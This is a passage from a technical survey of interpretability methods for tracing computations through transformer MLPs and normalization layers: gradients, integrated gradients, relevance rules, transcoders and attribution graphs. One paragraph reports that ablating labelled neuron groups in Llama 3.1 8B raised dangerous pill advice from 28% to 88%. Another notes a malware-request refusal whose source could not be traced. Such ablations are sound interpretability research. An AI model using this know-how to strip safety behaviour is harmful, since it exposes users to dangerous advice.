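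The full gradient is $(0.7, -1.1, 0.1, 0.3)/2.24$. Its cosine with $y$ is 0.95, but its dot product with $x$ is $(2.8 - 2.2 - 0.6)/2.24 = 0$. The dot product is zero for every input and every $y$, because stretching the activation doesn't change LayerNorm's output, so the slope along the activation must be zero. The projection removes exactly the component of $y$ that would have produced the contribution.

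Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, proved this as a failure of conservation, the requirement that the credit given to a layer's inputs should add up to the credit given to its outputs. With credit measured as gradient times activation, they found that

$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}\right)\sum_j R(y_j),$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that implementations add to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. If the variance is 1 and $\epsilon$ is 0.00001, about a thousandth of one percent of the credit survives. Their remedy is to treat the divisor as a constant on the backward pass. The output of the model stays the same, and the change to the code is one instruction in each normalization layer.

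As in direct logit attribution, treating $\sigma$ as a constant gives contributions, while the full gradient gives the causal effect of a small change. The constant divisor is the right choice for a vector whose dot product with the activations should measure how far they push an observable. Comparisons between prompts depend less on this choice, because the missing component shifts the scores of similar prompts by similar amounts.

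### Magnitudes

A normalization layer also divides the vector by $\lVert Px \rVert$. Dunefsky and Cohan measured the average norm of the input to each normalization layer over their 600 pronoun prompts and found that it differed widely between layers. They therefore approximate the gradient as $(\sqrt{d}/\lVert x \rVert)\,\Gamma y$, replacing $\lVert x \rVert$ with a typical norm for that layer. This approximation drops the projection along the activation, so it also avoids the vanishing dot product.

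The division matters when a researcher uses the length of a feature vector to guess how important a component is. Suppose that a path begins with a normalization layer and that $y'$ is the vector just after it. The vector before it is roughly $y = (\sqrt{d}/\lVert x \rVert)\,\Gamma y'$, and its dot product with the input is

$$y \cdot x \approx \sqrt{d}\,\lVert \Gamma y' \rVert \cos\theta ,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $x$ and $\Gamma y'$. The norm of $x$ has cancelled. If two heads have equally long vectors $y'$, but one reads a stream of norm 50 and the other a stream of norm 500, the first head's $y$ is ten times as long although the typical contributions are the same. The rule is therefore to leave out the factor $1/\lVert x \rVert$ of the first normalization layer on the path when comparing lengths.

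A ranking of single heads or single MLPs can ignore normalization, because the only remaining factor comes from the normalization before the unembedding and is the same for all of them. Longer paths also pass through normalization layers in the middle, so ranking them has to include those layers' factors.

Many recent models, including the Llama 3 family, use RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square of the entries without subtracting the mean. This removes the projection $P$ and leaves only the one along the activation. The bound in Theorem 1 shrinks to $\arccos\sqrt{1 - 1/d}$, about 0.022 radians at a width of 2,048. Dunefsky and Cohan add that with RMSNorm the random vector can be the input instead of the observable, so the result holds for any fixed observable as long as the activation has no special alignment with it. As with LayerNorm, scaling the input doesn't change the output,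 so the full gradient still has a dot product of zero with the input.

### First-order approximation of an MLP

For an MLP layer $W_{out}\, g(W_{in} x)$, the backward step at $x_0$ gives

$$v = W_{in}^T\,\big[\,g'(W_{in} x_0) \odot W_{out}^T\, y\,\big].$$

The product $W_{out}^T y$ has one entry per neuron, which measures how strongly that neuron writes along $y$. The factor $g'$ multiplies each entry by the slope of the neuron's response at $x_0$, and $W_{in}^T$ combines the results into a direction $v$ in the stream that the layer reads. Near $x_0$, the layer's output along $y$ is about $v \cdot x + c$, with $c = y \cdot \mathrm{MLP}(x_0) - v \cdot x_0$. The constant $c$ cancels in comparisons between prompts, but the layer's contribution on a single prompt includes it.

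Only the slopes depend on $x_0$. Consider a neuron with the ReLU activation, which outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. On one prompt the neuron's input is −2 and on a contrasting prompt it is +3, so its output goes from 0 to 3. The slope at −2 is 0, which predicts no change, and the slope at +3 is 1, which predicts a change of 5. The average slope over the interval, $3/5 = 0.6$, gives the correct change of 3.

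With GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in language models, the gradient can even have the wrong sign. GELU's slope is about −0.09 at an input of −2, but its output rises by about 3 as the input goes from −2 to +3. Researchers call this problem saturation. The response is almost flat at the chosen point, so the gradient there is a poor guide to the effect of larger changes.

The response can be far from linear. In one of their own experiments, Dunefsky and Cohan took the vector for their occupation observable at the input to head 6::6 and used it to push the activations of male names towards those of female names. If the model were linear and depended only on that direction, the average score would have moved from −2.95 to 5.01. It moved to −0.55, 30% of the way. Doubling the push moved the score to 4.88, more than tripling the effect. The push passes through later attention patterns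 as well as MLPs, so the MLPs may not cause all of the nonlinearity.

### The gradient at the zero crossing

To avoid saturated points, Dunefsky and Cohan choose $x_0$ using two contrasting inputs. For " her" minus " him", $x_-$ comes from a prompt with a male name and $x_+$ from a prompt with a female name. They define $m(x) = n \cdot \mathrm{MLP}(x)$, with $m(x_-) < 0$ and $m(x_+) > 0$. Because an MLP is continuous, $m(x_0) = 0$ at some point $x_0$ on the straight line between the two inputs. They find this point with an optimization library and take the gradient there. They reason that the layer is switching from one answer to the other at $x_0$, so it is less likely to be flat there than at either input.

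This heuristic is sensible, but it makes several assumptions. The first is that the sign changes. The whole model's preference flips between " her" and " him", but a single MLP layer might favour " him" after both names, only less strongly after the female one, and then there would be no crossing to find.

The method also treats zero as a special value, which it isn't for a single neuron. Suppose the ReLU neuron above contributes its output minus 1, so that the observable goes from −1 to +2. The observable crosses zero where the neuron's input is 1, and the slope there is 1, so the method would predict a change of 5 instead of 3. It avoids the flat region but doesn't find the average slope. In a layer with thousands of neurons, the observable is zero where the positive and negative contributions balance, and any individual neuron may still be saturated there. For a smooth MLP, the mean value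 theorem guarantees a point on the line where the slope along the line equals the average, but that point need not be the zero crossing.

$x_0$ is a blend of two activations, and the model may never produce anything like it on real text. There may also be several crossings, and the result then depends on which one the optimizer reaches.

### Integrated gradients

Instead of searching for one good point, integrated gradients averages the gradient over the whole line from a baseline $x'$ to the input $x$:

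$$\bar v = \int_0^1 \nabla m\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha, \qquad \bar v \cdot (x - x') = m(x) - m(x') .$$

The second equation is the completeness property. *Observable Propagation* uses a gradient at a single point instead of $\bar v$, but the rest of the backward pass can stay the same. For the ReLU neuron, $\bar v$ contains the slope 0.6.

The integral generally needs many gradient evaluations, but for a plain MLP with one hidden layer, two forward passes give all the slopes exactly. Each neuron's input moves in a straight line from $a$ to $b$, so the average slope is $(g(b) - g(a))/(b - a)$. This shortcut fails for the gated MLPs in many newer models, where each neuron's output is a product of two quantities that both change along the line.

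*Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (2023) used integrated gradients inside transformer layers because the shares the method assigns add up to the output. Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026), in *LIG*, used it as a propagation rule at each boundary between an attention block and an MLP. They tested this on BERT-base, an older 12-layer model, with 1,700 sentences. For each layer, they multiplied the attention shares by the MLP shares, summed over heads, and compared the result with integrated gradients applied to the whole layer. The two never agreed exactly. When the baseline for the whole layer was the output token's own vector, the best combination of attention and MLP baselines gave an average distance of 0.214 between the two sets of shares. The choice of attention baseline strongly affected the agreement, while switching between the two best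 MLP baselines changed the distance by at most about 0.001.

Completeness at every boundary therefore doesn't guarantee that a chain of steps matches a direct calculation. *LIG* also reduces each block's output to the length of its deviation from the baseline before attributing it. This gives a weight from one token to another but discards the direction, so the method would need changes before it could carry an observable.

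An all-zero baseline is a bad choice for integrated gradients through normalization. LayerNorm gives the same output for $x$ and for $x$ shrunk to a tenth of its size, so nearly all of the change in output happens very close to zero, and a numerical average over evenly spaced points misses it. *LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) tested integrated gradients with 50 steps on an image transformer. In a test that deletes the highest-ranked parts of an image first, integrated gradients scored 36.6, gradient times input scored 37.0, and a random ranking scored 26.9 (higher is better).

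*IG-Lens* (2026) avoids the problem by using actual hidden states as the endpoints. It integrates along the line from a mean hidden vector to the first chosen layer's stream, then to the next layer's, and so on to the final one. The method passes each point through the last normalization, the unembedding and the softmax. Since each segment begins where the previous one ended, the layers' shares add up to the final probability minus the baseline's. The method can therefore attribute a probability, which no fixed weighted sum of logits can express. However, the shares apply only to the token and prompt being analyzed, and they measure each layer's contribution as a whole without tracing what one layer passes to another.

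Circuit-discovery methods apply the same averaging to whole paths from the input embeddings because a gradient taken where the output is locally flat underestimates an important connection (*Beyond Patching*, 2026).

### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the conservation requirement. It gives the chosen output as an initial amount of relevance and hands this amount down from layer to layer, with a separate rule for each kind of operation. The relevance of an activation $a_i$ has the form $a_i \rho_i$, and the coefficients $\rho$ take the place of the gradient. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, list the rules for transformers:

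- For normalization, treat the divisor as a constant, as Ali and colleagues proposed.
- For attention, treat the attention pattern as a constant.
- For GELU and similar functions, which have the form $z\,\Phi(z)$, treat $\Phi(z)$ as a constant. The neuron's coefficient is then $g(z)/z$.
- For two multiplied quantities, halve the gradient, because the ordinary gradient credits the full product to each factor and so counts it twice.
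- For linear layers, the simplest rule is the ordinary gradient.

Only the third rule changes the MLP. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early versions of the method for transformers used special rules only inside the attention blocks and did not pass relevance through the MLPs. The ratio $g(z)/z$ is the average slope between 0 and the neuron's current input, so it equals the coefficient that integrated gradients would give for that neuron with a baseline of 0. At an input of −2, GELU's coefficient is 0.02, while its gradient is −0.09. The coefficient corrects the gradient's wrong sign but is still far below 0.61, the average slope between −2 and +3.

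Despite this, the rules work well in practice. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested them as a replacement for the gradient in attribution patching. This technique, introduced in Nanda's *Attribution Patching*, estimates the effect of swapping an activation between two prompts by multiplying the difference between the activations by the gradient. It takes two forward passes and one backward pass to estimate the effects for all components. The researchers compared the estimates with the effects measured by activation patching, which performs each swap and reruns the model. They used 100 pairs of prompts in which two people go somewhere and one gives the other an object, with the names swapped in the second prompt of each pair. The table shows the correlation of each estimate with the measured effects.

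| Model and component | Plain gradient | RelP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, MLP outputs | 0.006 | 0.956 |
| GPT-2 Small, MLP outputs | 0.195 | 0.992 |
| Gemma2-2B, MLP outputs | 0.910 | 0.952 |
| Qwen2-7B, MLP outputs | 0.471 | 0.622 |
| GPT-2 Small, attention outputs | 0.979 | 0.962 |
| GPT-2 Small, residual stream | 0.753 | 0.968 |

The jump from 0.006 to 0.956 is the largest improvement among the results for MLP outputs. The gradient was already good for Gemma2-2B, RelP was still mediocre for the largest model, and RelP was slightly worse than the gradient for the attention outputs of GPT-2 Small. The experiments also let the attention patterns vary, so they don't test the combination of rules that a backward trace with frozen patterns would use. Correlation doesn't measure overall scale, so a method could rank components well and still get the size of their effects wrong.

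It is uncertain how much each rule contributes to RelP. Nanda had found that the gradient worked decently for small activations, such as the output of one head, and badly for large ones, such as the whole residual stream. LayerNorm was one suspected cause. But Baroni and colleagues found that removing GPT-2 Small's normalization layers did not improve attribution patching on the same kind of prompt, which points to the MLPs or attention instead.

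Repairing one layer is unlikely to be enough. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) expanded the error of attribution patching to second order. For a change $\delta$ in an activation, the leading error is $\frac{1}{2}\delta^T H \delta$, where $H$ holds the second derivatives of the output with respect to that activation. They found that this curvature came mostly from the rest of the network. It was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature of the neuron's own activation function and almost uncorrelated with it. A correction based on the neuron alone produced errors above 750%. RelP is compatible with this finding because it changes the backward pass at every later layer as well. So in a trace along a path, a well-chosen slope in an early MLP doesn't help much if the later MLPs on the path have poor ones.

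Zhang and Wang correct the estimate by computing $H\delta$ directly, which takes about three times as much compute as one backward pass. On Llama-3.1-8B, a version that splits $\delta$ into five steps reduced the error by up to 82%. Their correction amounts to adding $\frac{1}{2}H\delta$ to the gradient, and the resulting vector is specific to the pair of prompts that produced $\delta$.

### Freezing every nonlinearity

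Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, applies the idea of constants to the entire model. Each operation in many current models has the form $A(x)\,x$, a matrix that depends on the input times the input itself. In normalization, $A(x)$ contains the divisor. In attention it contains the pattern, and in an activation function such as $z \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(z)$ it is the sigmoid. Golden runs the model on a prompt, freezes every $A(x)$ at the value it took, and differentiates what is left. The result, the detached Jacobian, is one matrix $J_i$ for each input token, and the model's final output vector is

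$$\text{output} = \sum_i J_i\, x_i .$$

This sum matched the output to within rounding error, with a relative error below $10^{-13}$, in models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families with up to 14 billion parameters. The ordinary Jacobian gave a result far from the output. Multiplying $J_i^T$ by the observable's direction at the output gives a vector for token $i$. Taking the dot product of each token's vector with its input vector and adding the results over all tokens reproduces the observable exactly. The method requires linear layers without bias terms. GPT-2 and GPT-Neo have biases, so the sum would need an additional constant for those models.

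The exactness is not very informative, because the frozen factors come from the same forward pass that produced the output, so the sum repeats that calculation. More than one vector can also give an exact sum. Suppose a gated unit computes $f(x) = x_1 x_2$ and the input is $(2, 3)$, giving an output of 6. Freezing the first factor gives the vector $(0, 2)$, freezing the second gives $(3, 0)$, and the half rule from relevance propagation gives $(1.5, 1)$. All three have a dot product of 6 with the input, but they divide the 6 differently between the two entries. Golden freezes the gate while RelP halves the gradient, so they can produce different directions from the same gated MLP without either making an error.

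### Which vectors carry over to other prompts

If a path contains only attention heads and normalization layers, the direction comes almost entirely from the model's weights. The same vector works for every prompt, apart from a scale factor and the attention weights, as long as it isn't strongly aligned with the activations. If the path includes an MLP, one vector no longer works for every prompt, because every method has to take the MLP's slopes from particular inputs. The table gives the slope for a GELU neuron whose input is −2 on one prompt and +3 on another.

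| Method | Slope of the neuron | At −2 | At +3 | What it gets exactly right | Scope of the vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at one input | $g'(z)$ | −0.09 | 1.01 | very small changes | reusable where the slopes stay similar |
| Integrated gradients between the two | $(g(b)-g(a))/(b-a)$ | 0.61 | 0.61 | the change from one prompt to the other | that pair of prompts |
| Relevance rule or frozen factor | $g(z)/z$ | 0.02 | 1.00 | the neuron's output on that prompt | that prompt |

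The gradient at the zero crossing belongs in the first row, with $z$ taken at the crossing. Dunefsky and Cohan compute it once and then apply the same vector to new prompts, so theirs is the only one of these methods meant to produce a reusable vector. The mathematics doesn't justify this reuse, so the justification has to come from the vector's accuracy on prompts that weren't used to choose $x_0$.

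The last two rows describe the model only near the input they were computed on. The coefficient of 1.00 from the second prompt would give an output of −2 for this neuron on the first prompt, where the true value is about −0.05. Golden warns that the detached Jacobian is extremely different even at nearby inputs and has to be recomputed for every sequence. Some of its content does seem to transfer to other prompts. Golden took the matrices for the phrase "The Golden Gate" at an intermediate layer, applied them to unrelated prompts and mixed the result into the model's activations. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. This was a pilot with one printed example for each of three models, and steering text towards a topic is a much looser test than predicting a logit difference.

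Averaging the results of any of the local methods over many inputs gives a reusable vector. The Jacobian lens averages ordinary gradients over 1,000 prompts, and a researcher could also average integrated gradients over many contrasting pairs. This works well for neurons that respond similarly across the inputs. But if a neuron is active in half the prompts and inactive in the rest, the average gives it half its active slope, which is wrong for every prompt.

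## Tracing through MLPs with learned features or single neurons

A linear approximation of an MLP merges all of the layer's neurons into one vector, and that vector changes with the set of neurons that happen to be active. The alternative is to keep the units of the layer apart and trace through them one at a time. Each unit $i$ has an input vector $e_i$, which determines what activates it, and an output vector $d_i$, which it adds to the residual stream when active. In an ordinary MLP these are a row of $W_{in}$ and a column of $W_{out}$. Apart from a constant, the layer's output is

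$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i a_i(x)\, d_i , \qquad a_i(x) = g(e_i \cdot x + b_i),$$

so the layer contributes $\sum_i a_i(x)\,(y \cdot d_i)$ along any later vector $y$. This sum is exact, because the nonlinearity affects only the activations $a_i$. To go further back, the researcher picks an active unit and starts a new trace from $e_i$, to find out what activated it.

If $g$ is ReLU, an active unit has the activation $e_i \cdot x + b_i$, and carrying $y$ back through that unit gives $(y \cdot d_i)\,e_i$. Adding up these vectors over all the active units gives the gradient of the whole layer, which is the single vector used in a linear approximation. This sum can hide large contributions that cancel. Suppose two units are active, with input vectors $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, no biases, and values of 2 and −2 for $y \cdot d_i$. On the input $(3,3)$, the first unit contributes 6 and the second −6,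 but the combined vector $(2,-2)$ has a dot product of 0 with the input.

### Transcoders

An MLP's own neurons are awkward units, because many are active at once and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda replace an MLP layer with a transcoder, a wider layer of ReLU units, called features, of which only a few are active on any token. Their transcoders for GPT-2 Small have 24,576 features each, against 3,072 neurons in the original layer. Training minimizes

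$$\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i(x),$$

where $\mathrm{TC}(x)$ is the transcoder's output and $z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$. The first term rewards an accurate imitation of the MLP, and the second keeps most features at zero.

Write $f_{enc}$ for a feature's input vector and $f_{dec}$ for its output vector. An active feature $i$ adds $z_i\, f_{dec}^{\,i}$ to the stream, and a feature $i'$ in a later layer reads the stream by taking the dot product with its own input vector. The earlier feature therefore contributes

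$$z_i(x)\,\big(f_{dec}^{\,i} \cdot f_{enc}^{\,i'}\big)$$

to the later one. The activation $z_i$ depends on the prompt. The dot product contains only trained weights, so it is the same for every prompt, apart from a scale factor for normalization. If it is 0.5 and the earlier feature has an activation of 4, the later feature receives 2. On a prompt where the earlier feature is inactive, the later one receives nothing, but the connection is still 0.5. (The formula leaves out the later feature's bias and its ReLU, so it explains the activation only of features that are active.)

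This split addresses a weakness of methods that examine one prompt at a time. If patching shows that a feature for Polish surnames activates some later feature, the experiment can't show whether English surnames would also activate it, or whether Polish surnames sometimes don't. The fixed connections show every earlier feature that could contribute directly to the later one.

Many of those connections are noise, however. Two layers of 24,576 features each have about 600 million possible connections, and with so many vectors in 768 dimensions, most dot products will differ from zero by chance. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) keeps only the connections that are statistical outliers, then runs the model to check that the suggested tokens activate the feature. But many features depend on context, and a list of tokens taken from the weights can't describe those reliably.

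### A feature as a starting point for the trace

Attention heads can also carry information between features. The backward step through a head is the same as for an observable, with the feature's input vector in place of $W_U^T n$. If a head attends from position $t$ to position $s$ with weight $A_{ts}$, position $s$ contributes

$$A_{ts}\,\big(W_{OV}^T f_{enc}\big) \cdot x_s$$

to the feature at $t$. The next step, through an earlier feature, turns the current vector $f'$ into $(f' \cdot f_{dec})\,f_{enc}$, which is the rule for a single ReLU unit. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda credit this backward recursion to *Observable Propagation*.

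The product $W_E^T f_{enc}$, called a de-embedding, scores each token by how strongly its embedding alone would activate the feature. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which are mostly endings of Eastern European surnames. De-embeddings are most informative for early features like this one, because the inputs to later features also include the outputs of many other components.

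To test how much these tools reveal, the researchers picked features at random and tried to work out their meaning without reading any text that activated them. One was feature 355 in layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. They chose a prompt on which it was strongly active, at token 37, and traced the activation back:

- At token 37 itself, the main contributions came from two first-layer features whose de-embeddings were variants of the semicolon.
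- A feature at token 36 had years such as 1973 and 1971 as its top tokens.
- A feature at token 35 had strong fixed connections to two first-layer features, one for Eastern European surnames and one for English surnames.
- A feature at token 31 had the opening parenthesis as its top token.

The researchers guessed that the feature responds to semicolons in citations. When they looked at the text, the examples that activated the feature most strongly included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)", which was the prompt they had traced. The study was only partly blind, because first-layer features tend to represent single tokens and their de-embeddings reveal much of the hidden prompt. For this reason, the researchers did not allow themselves to use first-layer activations in six further studies. There were too few studies to determine how often the method finds the right meaning.

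### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) extended this procedure to whole prompts. It uses cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads the stream at one layer but can write to the reconstructed MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. This shortens the chains a researcher has to follow. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders gave a path through seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next, while the cross-layer version had only features in the first layer. The average path from the input to the output was 2.3 steps long with cross-layer transcoders, compared with 3.7 with per-layer ones.

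An attribution graph describes the model's computation on one prompt. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features and the most likely output tokens. To connect them, the researchers run the prompt and fix the attention patterns and the normalization divisors at the values they took. Everything between two features is then linear. For a source feature $s$ with activation $a_s$ and a target feature $t$ with input vector $e_t$, the strength of the connection is

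$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell} d_{s,\ell} \cdot \big(J_\ell^T e_t\big),$$

where $d_{s,\ell}$ is what $s$ writes at layer $\ell$, and $J_\ell$ is the linear map from there to the place where $t$ reads. The vector $J_\ell^T e_t$ is the target's input vector carried back along every path that passes only through attention heads and the residual stream, all added together.

In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each have a separate path to features that promote "DAG". Each path goes through features that promote the word's first letter in the right position. "National" has hardly any influence in the graph, and the researchers suspect that it acts mainly through attention patterns, which the graph treats as given.

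Replacing the MLPs without any correction changes the model's behaviour a good deal. The largest cross-layer transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, 30 million features left an error of 21.7%. With its MLPs replaced, the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test included only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence.

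The graphs therefore include error nodes, which add the difference between the real MLP output and the reconstruction at each layer and position. With this correction, the model reproduces the original activations and logits exactly. The error nodes guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the features are right. The match also holds for one prompt only, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes when describing the same correction for per-layer transcoders.

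An error node has outgoing connections but no incoming ones, so every trace that reaches one stops there. In an example graph for the 18-layer model, 61% of the influence on the output came from input tokens and 39% from error nodes, counting positive and negative effects alike. With per-layer transcoders, only 37% came from tokens. Errors can also concentrate in the part of the graph that matters. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled capitals and misspellings, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from.

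The graph also omits suppressed features because it shows only active ones. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for known people and places suppress a "can't answer" feature, so a graph of the resulting answer leaves that feature out unless the researcher adds it by hand.

The graphs predict the effects of some interventions. Ameisen and colleagues switched features off in the original model and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the effects on later features and the graph's influence scores. When they perturbed the original and corrected models in the same way, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the discrepancies grew over further layers. The cross-layer graph's shorter chains may contribute to these discrepancies. In the per-layer version of the Copenhagen example, Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other over several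 layers. If the original model does the same, the simpler cross-layer graph is wrong about the mechanism.

### Tracing the model's own neurons

The case for training transcoders depends on the assumption that neurons are too entangled to use directly. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests part of this assumption on Llama 3.1 8B by comparing neurons with the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which resemble transcoders but reconstruct a layer's activations instead of imitating its computation.

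The task was subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer " are" to " is". The measure $m$ was the logit difference between the two verb forms, which is an observable. For each of four sentence templates, the researchers ranked units by their attribution on 300 pairs of prompts, kept the top $k$ as a circuit $C$, and tested it on 40 new pairs. They replaced the activation of every unit outside the circuit with its average and computed

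$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{model}) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m(\varnothing)$ is the result with all the units averaged out. A value of 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces the model's preference. They also did the reverse, averaging out the circuit and keeping the rest. They call this score completeness (it is unrelated to the completeness of integrated gradients), and the ideal value is 0, since nothing outside the circuit should then be able to do the task.

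Arora and colleagues made neuron circuits competitive with SAE circuits through two changes. First, they defined neurons as the activations before an MLP layer's last matrix, where the nonlinearity acts on each number separately. Earlier comparisons had used the 4,096 entries of the layer's output, and the change made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Second, they replaced integrated gradients with RelP, the relevance rules that treat each nonlinearity as a constant factor. With both changes, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, matching SAE circuits of the same size. The model has roughly 460,000 neurons at each token position. Results were similar on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters.

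The comparison was fair to the SAEs because it let their circuits include error terms. But subject-verb agreement is a simple task, and the experiment did not include transcoders, which are a closer alternative to neurons for tracing through an MLP. A small circuit can be hard to read because its neurons may not have clear meanings, and the measure doesn't account for this. The connections are also less sparse. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness.

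They also traced a question from earlier work at Anthropic, which asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, the trace found 257 neurons with high attribution. The researchers picked out 23 by hand, using existing automatic descriptions, and sorted them into six groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states. In most of 50 such questions, changing the activation of a single "say a capital" neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state. The groups match those Anthropic had found with cross-layer transcoders in a different model, but because the researchers chose about a tenth of the neurons by hand, they may have favored ones that fit what they expected to find.

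### Grouping and describing the neurons

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replaced the hand-picking with an automatic procedure. It gives each neuron two profiles on every prompt. The first measures how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activation, and the second measures how much the neuron contributed to each of the most likely output tokens. Two neurons count as similar only if both profiles are similar. A clustering algorithm then groups the neurons, and a language model describes each group. To score a description, a second language model predicts the group's profile from the description alone, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values.

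On eight hand-made groups from the Dallas question, the automatic descriptions scored an average of 0.77 for inputs and 0.81 for outputs, compared with 0.78 and 0.65 for an expert's descriptions. The comparison favored the procedure, which generated 20 descriptions for each group and kept the highest-scoring one. When run from start to finish with 64 clusters, the procedure found a "Dallas Texas" group. Switching that group off lowered the probability of " Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised " Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Switching off most other clusters individually had little effect.

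The researchers then studied a prompt that leads the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B to give dangerous advice about pills in 28% of its answers. Switching off 13 neurons labelled "pills safety redirect" raised this share to 88%, but also raised the share of incoherent answers from 5% to 21%. Other labels were misleading. Switching off a group labelled "medication safety deflection" reduced the dangerous answers to 0%, and switching off one labelled "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled them to 56%, the opposite of what the labels suggest. The groups can therefore be useful for changing the model's behaviour even when their labels are wrong, but the labels need to be checked by intervening on the neurons.

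### The dispute over sparse features

Dunefsky and Cohan objected to SAEs on philosophical grounds, because training one assumes that the model has a set of "ground-truth features" to find. They thought this could fail if a later feature depends on a large number of earlier ones, or if the model combines vectors in unintuitive ways to perform a task. If a task depends a little on each of 2,000 features, pruning the graph to a small size would discard most of the mechanism. A vector carried back from an observable includes all 2,000 without anyone having to name them. Dunefsky and Cohan presented their method as a complement to SAEs, and Dunefsky's later work on transcoders combines the two.

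The case for sparse features starts from superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions or neurons by giving them overlapping directions. If so, many neurons will respond to mixtures of concepts, and a layer with more units, each rarely active, can separate them. Ameisen and colleagues compared both kinds of transcoder with a baseline that set all neurons below an activation threshold to zero. They found that the transcoders had more interpretable units and gave better reconstructions. Arora and colleagues object that this baseline selects neurons by activation rather than by their effect on the output, and that nobody had run the same tracing algorithm with neurons in place of transcoder features. The two results are compatible, because a few hundred neurons may be enough to control a behaviour and still be harder to interpret than the same number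 of trained features.

There is also evidence that transcoders and SAEs do not recover a fixed set of features. Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Larger transcoders split such features more finely, so the units depend partly on the size the researcher chose. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), reports that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several standard tests. Good scores on those tests are therefore weak evidence that the model uses the learned directions. These results support Dunefsky and Cohan's worry, though a feature that passes an intervention test can be useful without being part of any true set.

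Another drawback of transcoders is the compute needed to train them. Training one for a single layer took only about half an hour for GPT-2 Small and 3.5 hours for Pythia-1.4B on one GPU, but a full set for GPT-2 Small has about 450 million parameters, more than three times as many as the model. Cross-layer transcoders are larger still because each feature needs a separate output vector for every later layer, and *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training them, still lists their compute requirements as an open problem. Researchers can reuse trained transcoders for many traces, and for some open models they can avoid the training by using tools that Anthropic has released. If a model has no trained transcoders, its own neurons are the sensible first choice because they need no training and leave no reconstruction error.

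Using a single gradient vector takes less work than either, and a researcher can check whether the vector mixes several mechanisms. In a plain MLP, the gradient is a sum with one term per neuron, so splitting it takes no new training and almost no computation. If most of the vector comes from neurons with similar input vectors, the researcher can reasonably treat it as one feature. If large terms cancel and leave only a small remainder, as in the example with the units at 6 and −6, the researcher has to trace the neurons separately.

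## Choosing which paths to follow

We have to choose a path before we can trace backward along it. The earlier count of about $3 \times 10^{29}$ paths through GPT-Neo-1.3B left out the MLPs. With them, each of the 24 layers has 17 options for attention (16 heads or none) and 2 for the MLP, which makes $34^{24} \approx 6 \times 10^{36}$ paths, before counting the token positions a path can visit. The model has only about 81,000 direct connections from one component to a later one, counting the embedding and the logits as endpoints. Most practical methods therefore score components or connections and build paths from the highest-scoring ones, which works badly when the paths through a component cancel each other out.

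### Vector length as a first guess

The ranking that takes the least compute uses only the lengths of the feature vectors. If a head has the vector $y$ for some observable, then, ignoring the attention weight, an input $x$ contributes $y \cdot x = \lVert y \rVert\,\lVert x \rVert \cos\theta$. If we know nothing about the inputs, we have no reason to expect one head's inputs to align with its vector better than another's, so the head with the longest vector should have the largest typical contribution.

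Dunefsky and Cohan tested this on all the heads of GPT-Neo-1.3B for their two pronoun observables. They needed one forward pass per observable to estimate the normalization gradients. They then measured each head's average effect by path patching on pairs of prompts, one with a male name and the other with a female name. The table lists the top four heads by each measure.

| Observable | Rank | Longest vectors | Length | Largest effects | Effect on the logit difference |
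|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| " she" minus " he" | 1 | 18::11 | 237.3 | 17::14 | 5.004 |
| | 2 | 17::14 | 236.2 | 13::11 | 3.050 |
| | 3 | 13::11 | 186.4 | 15::13 | 1.199 |
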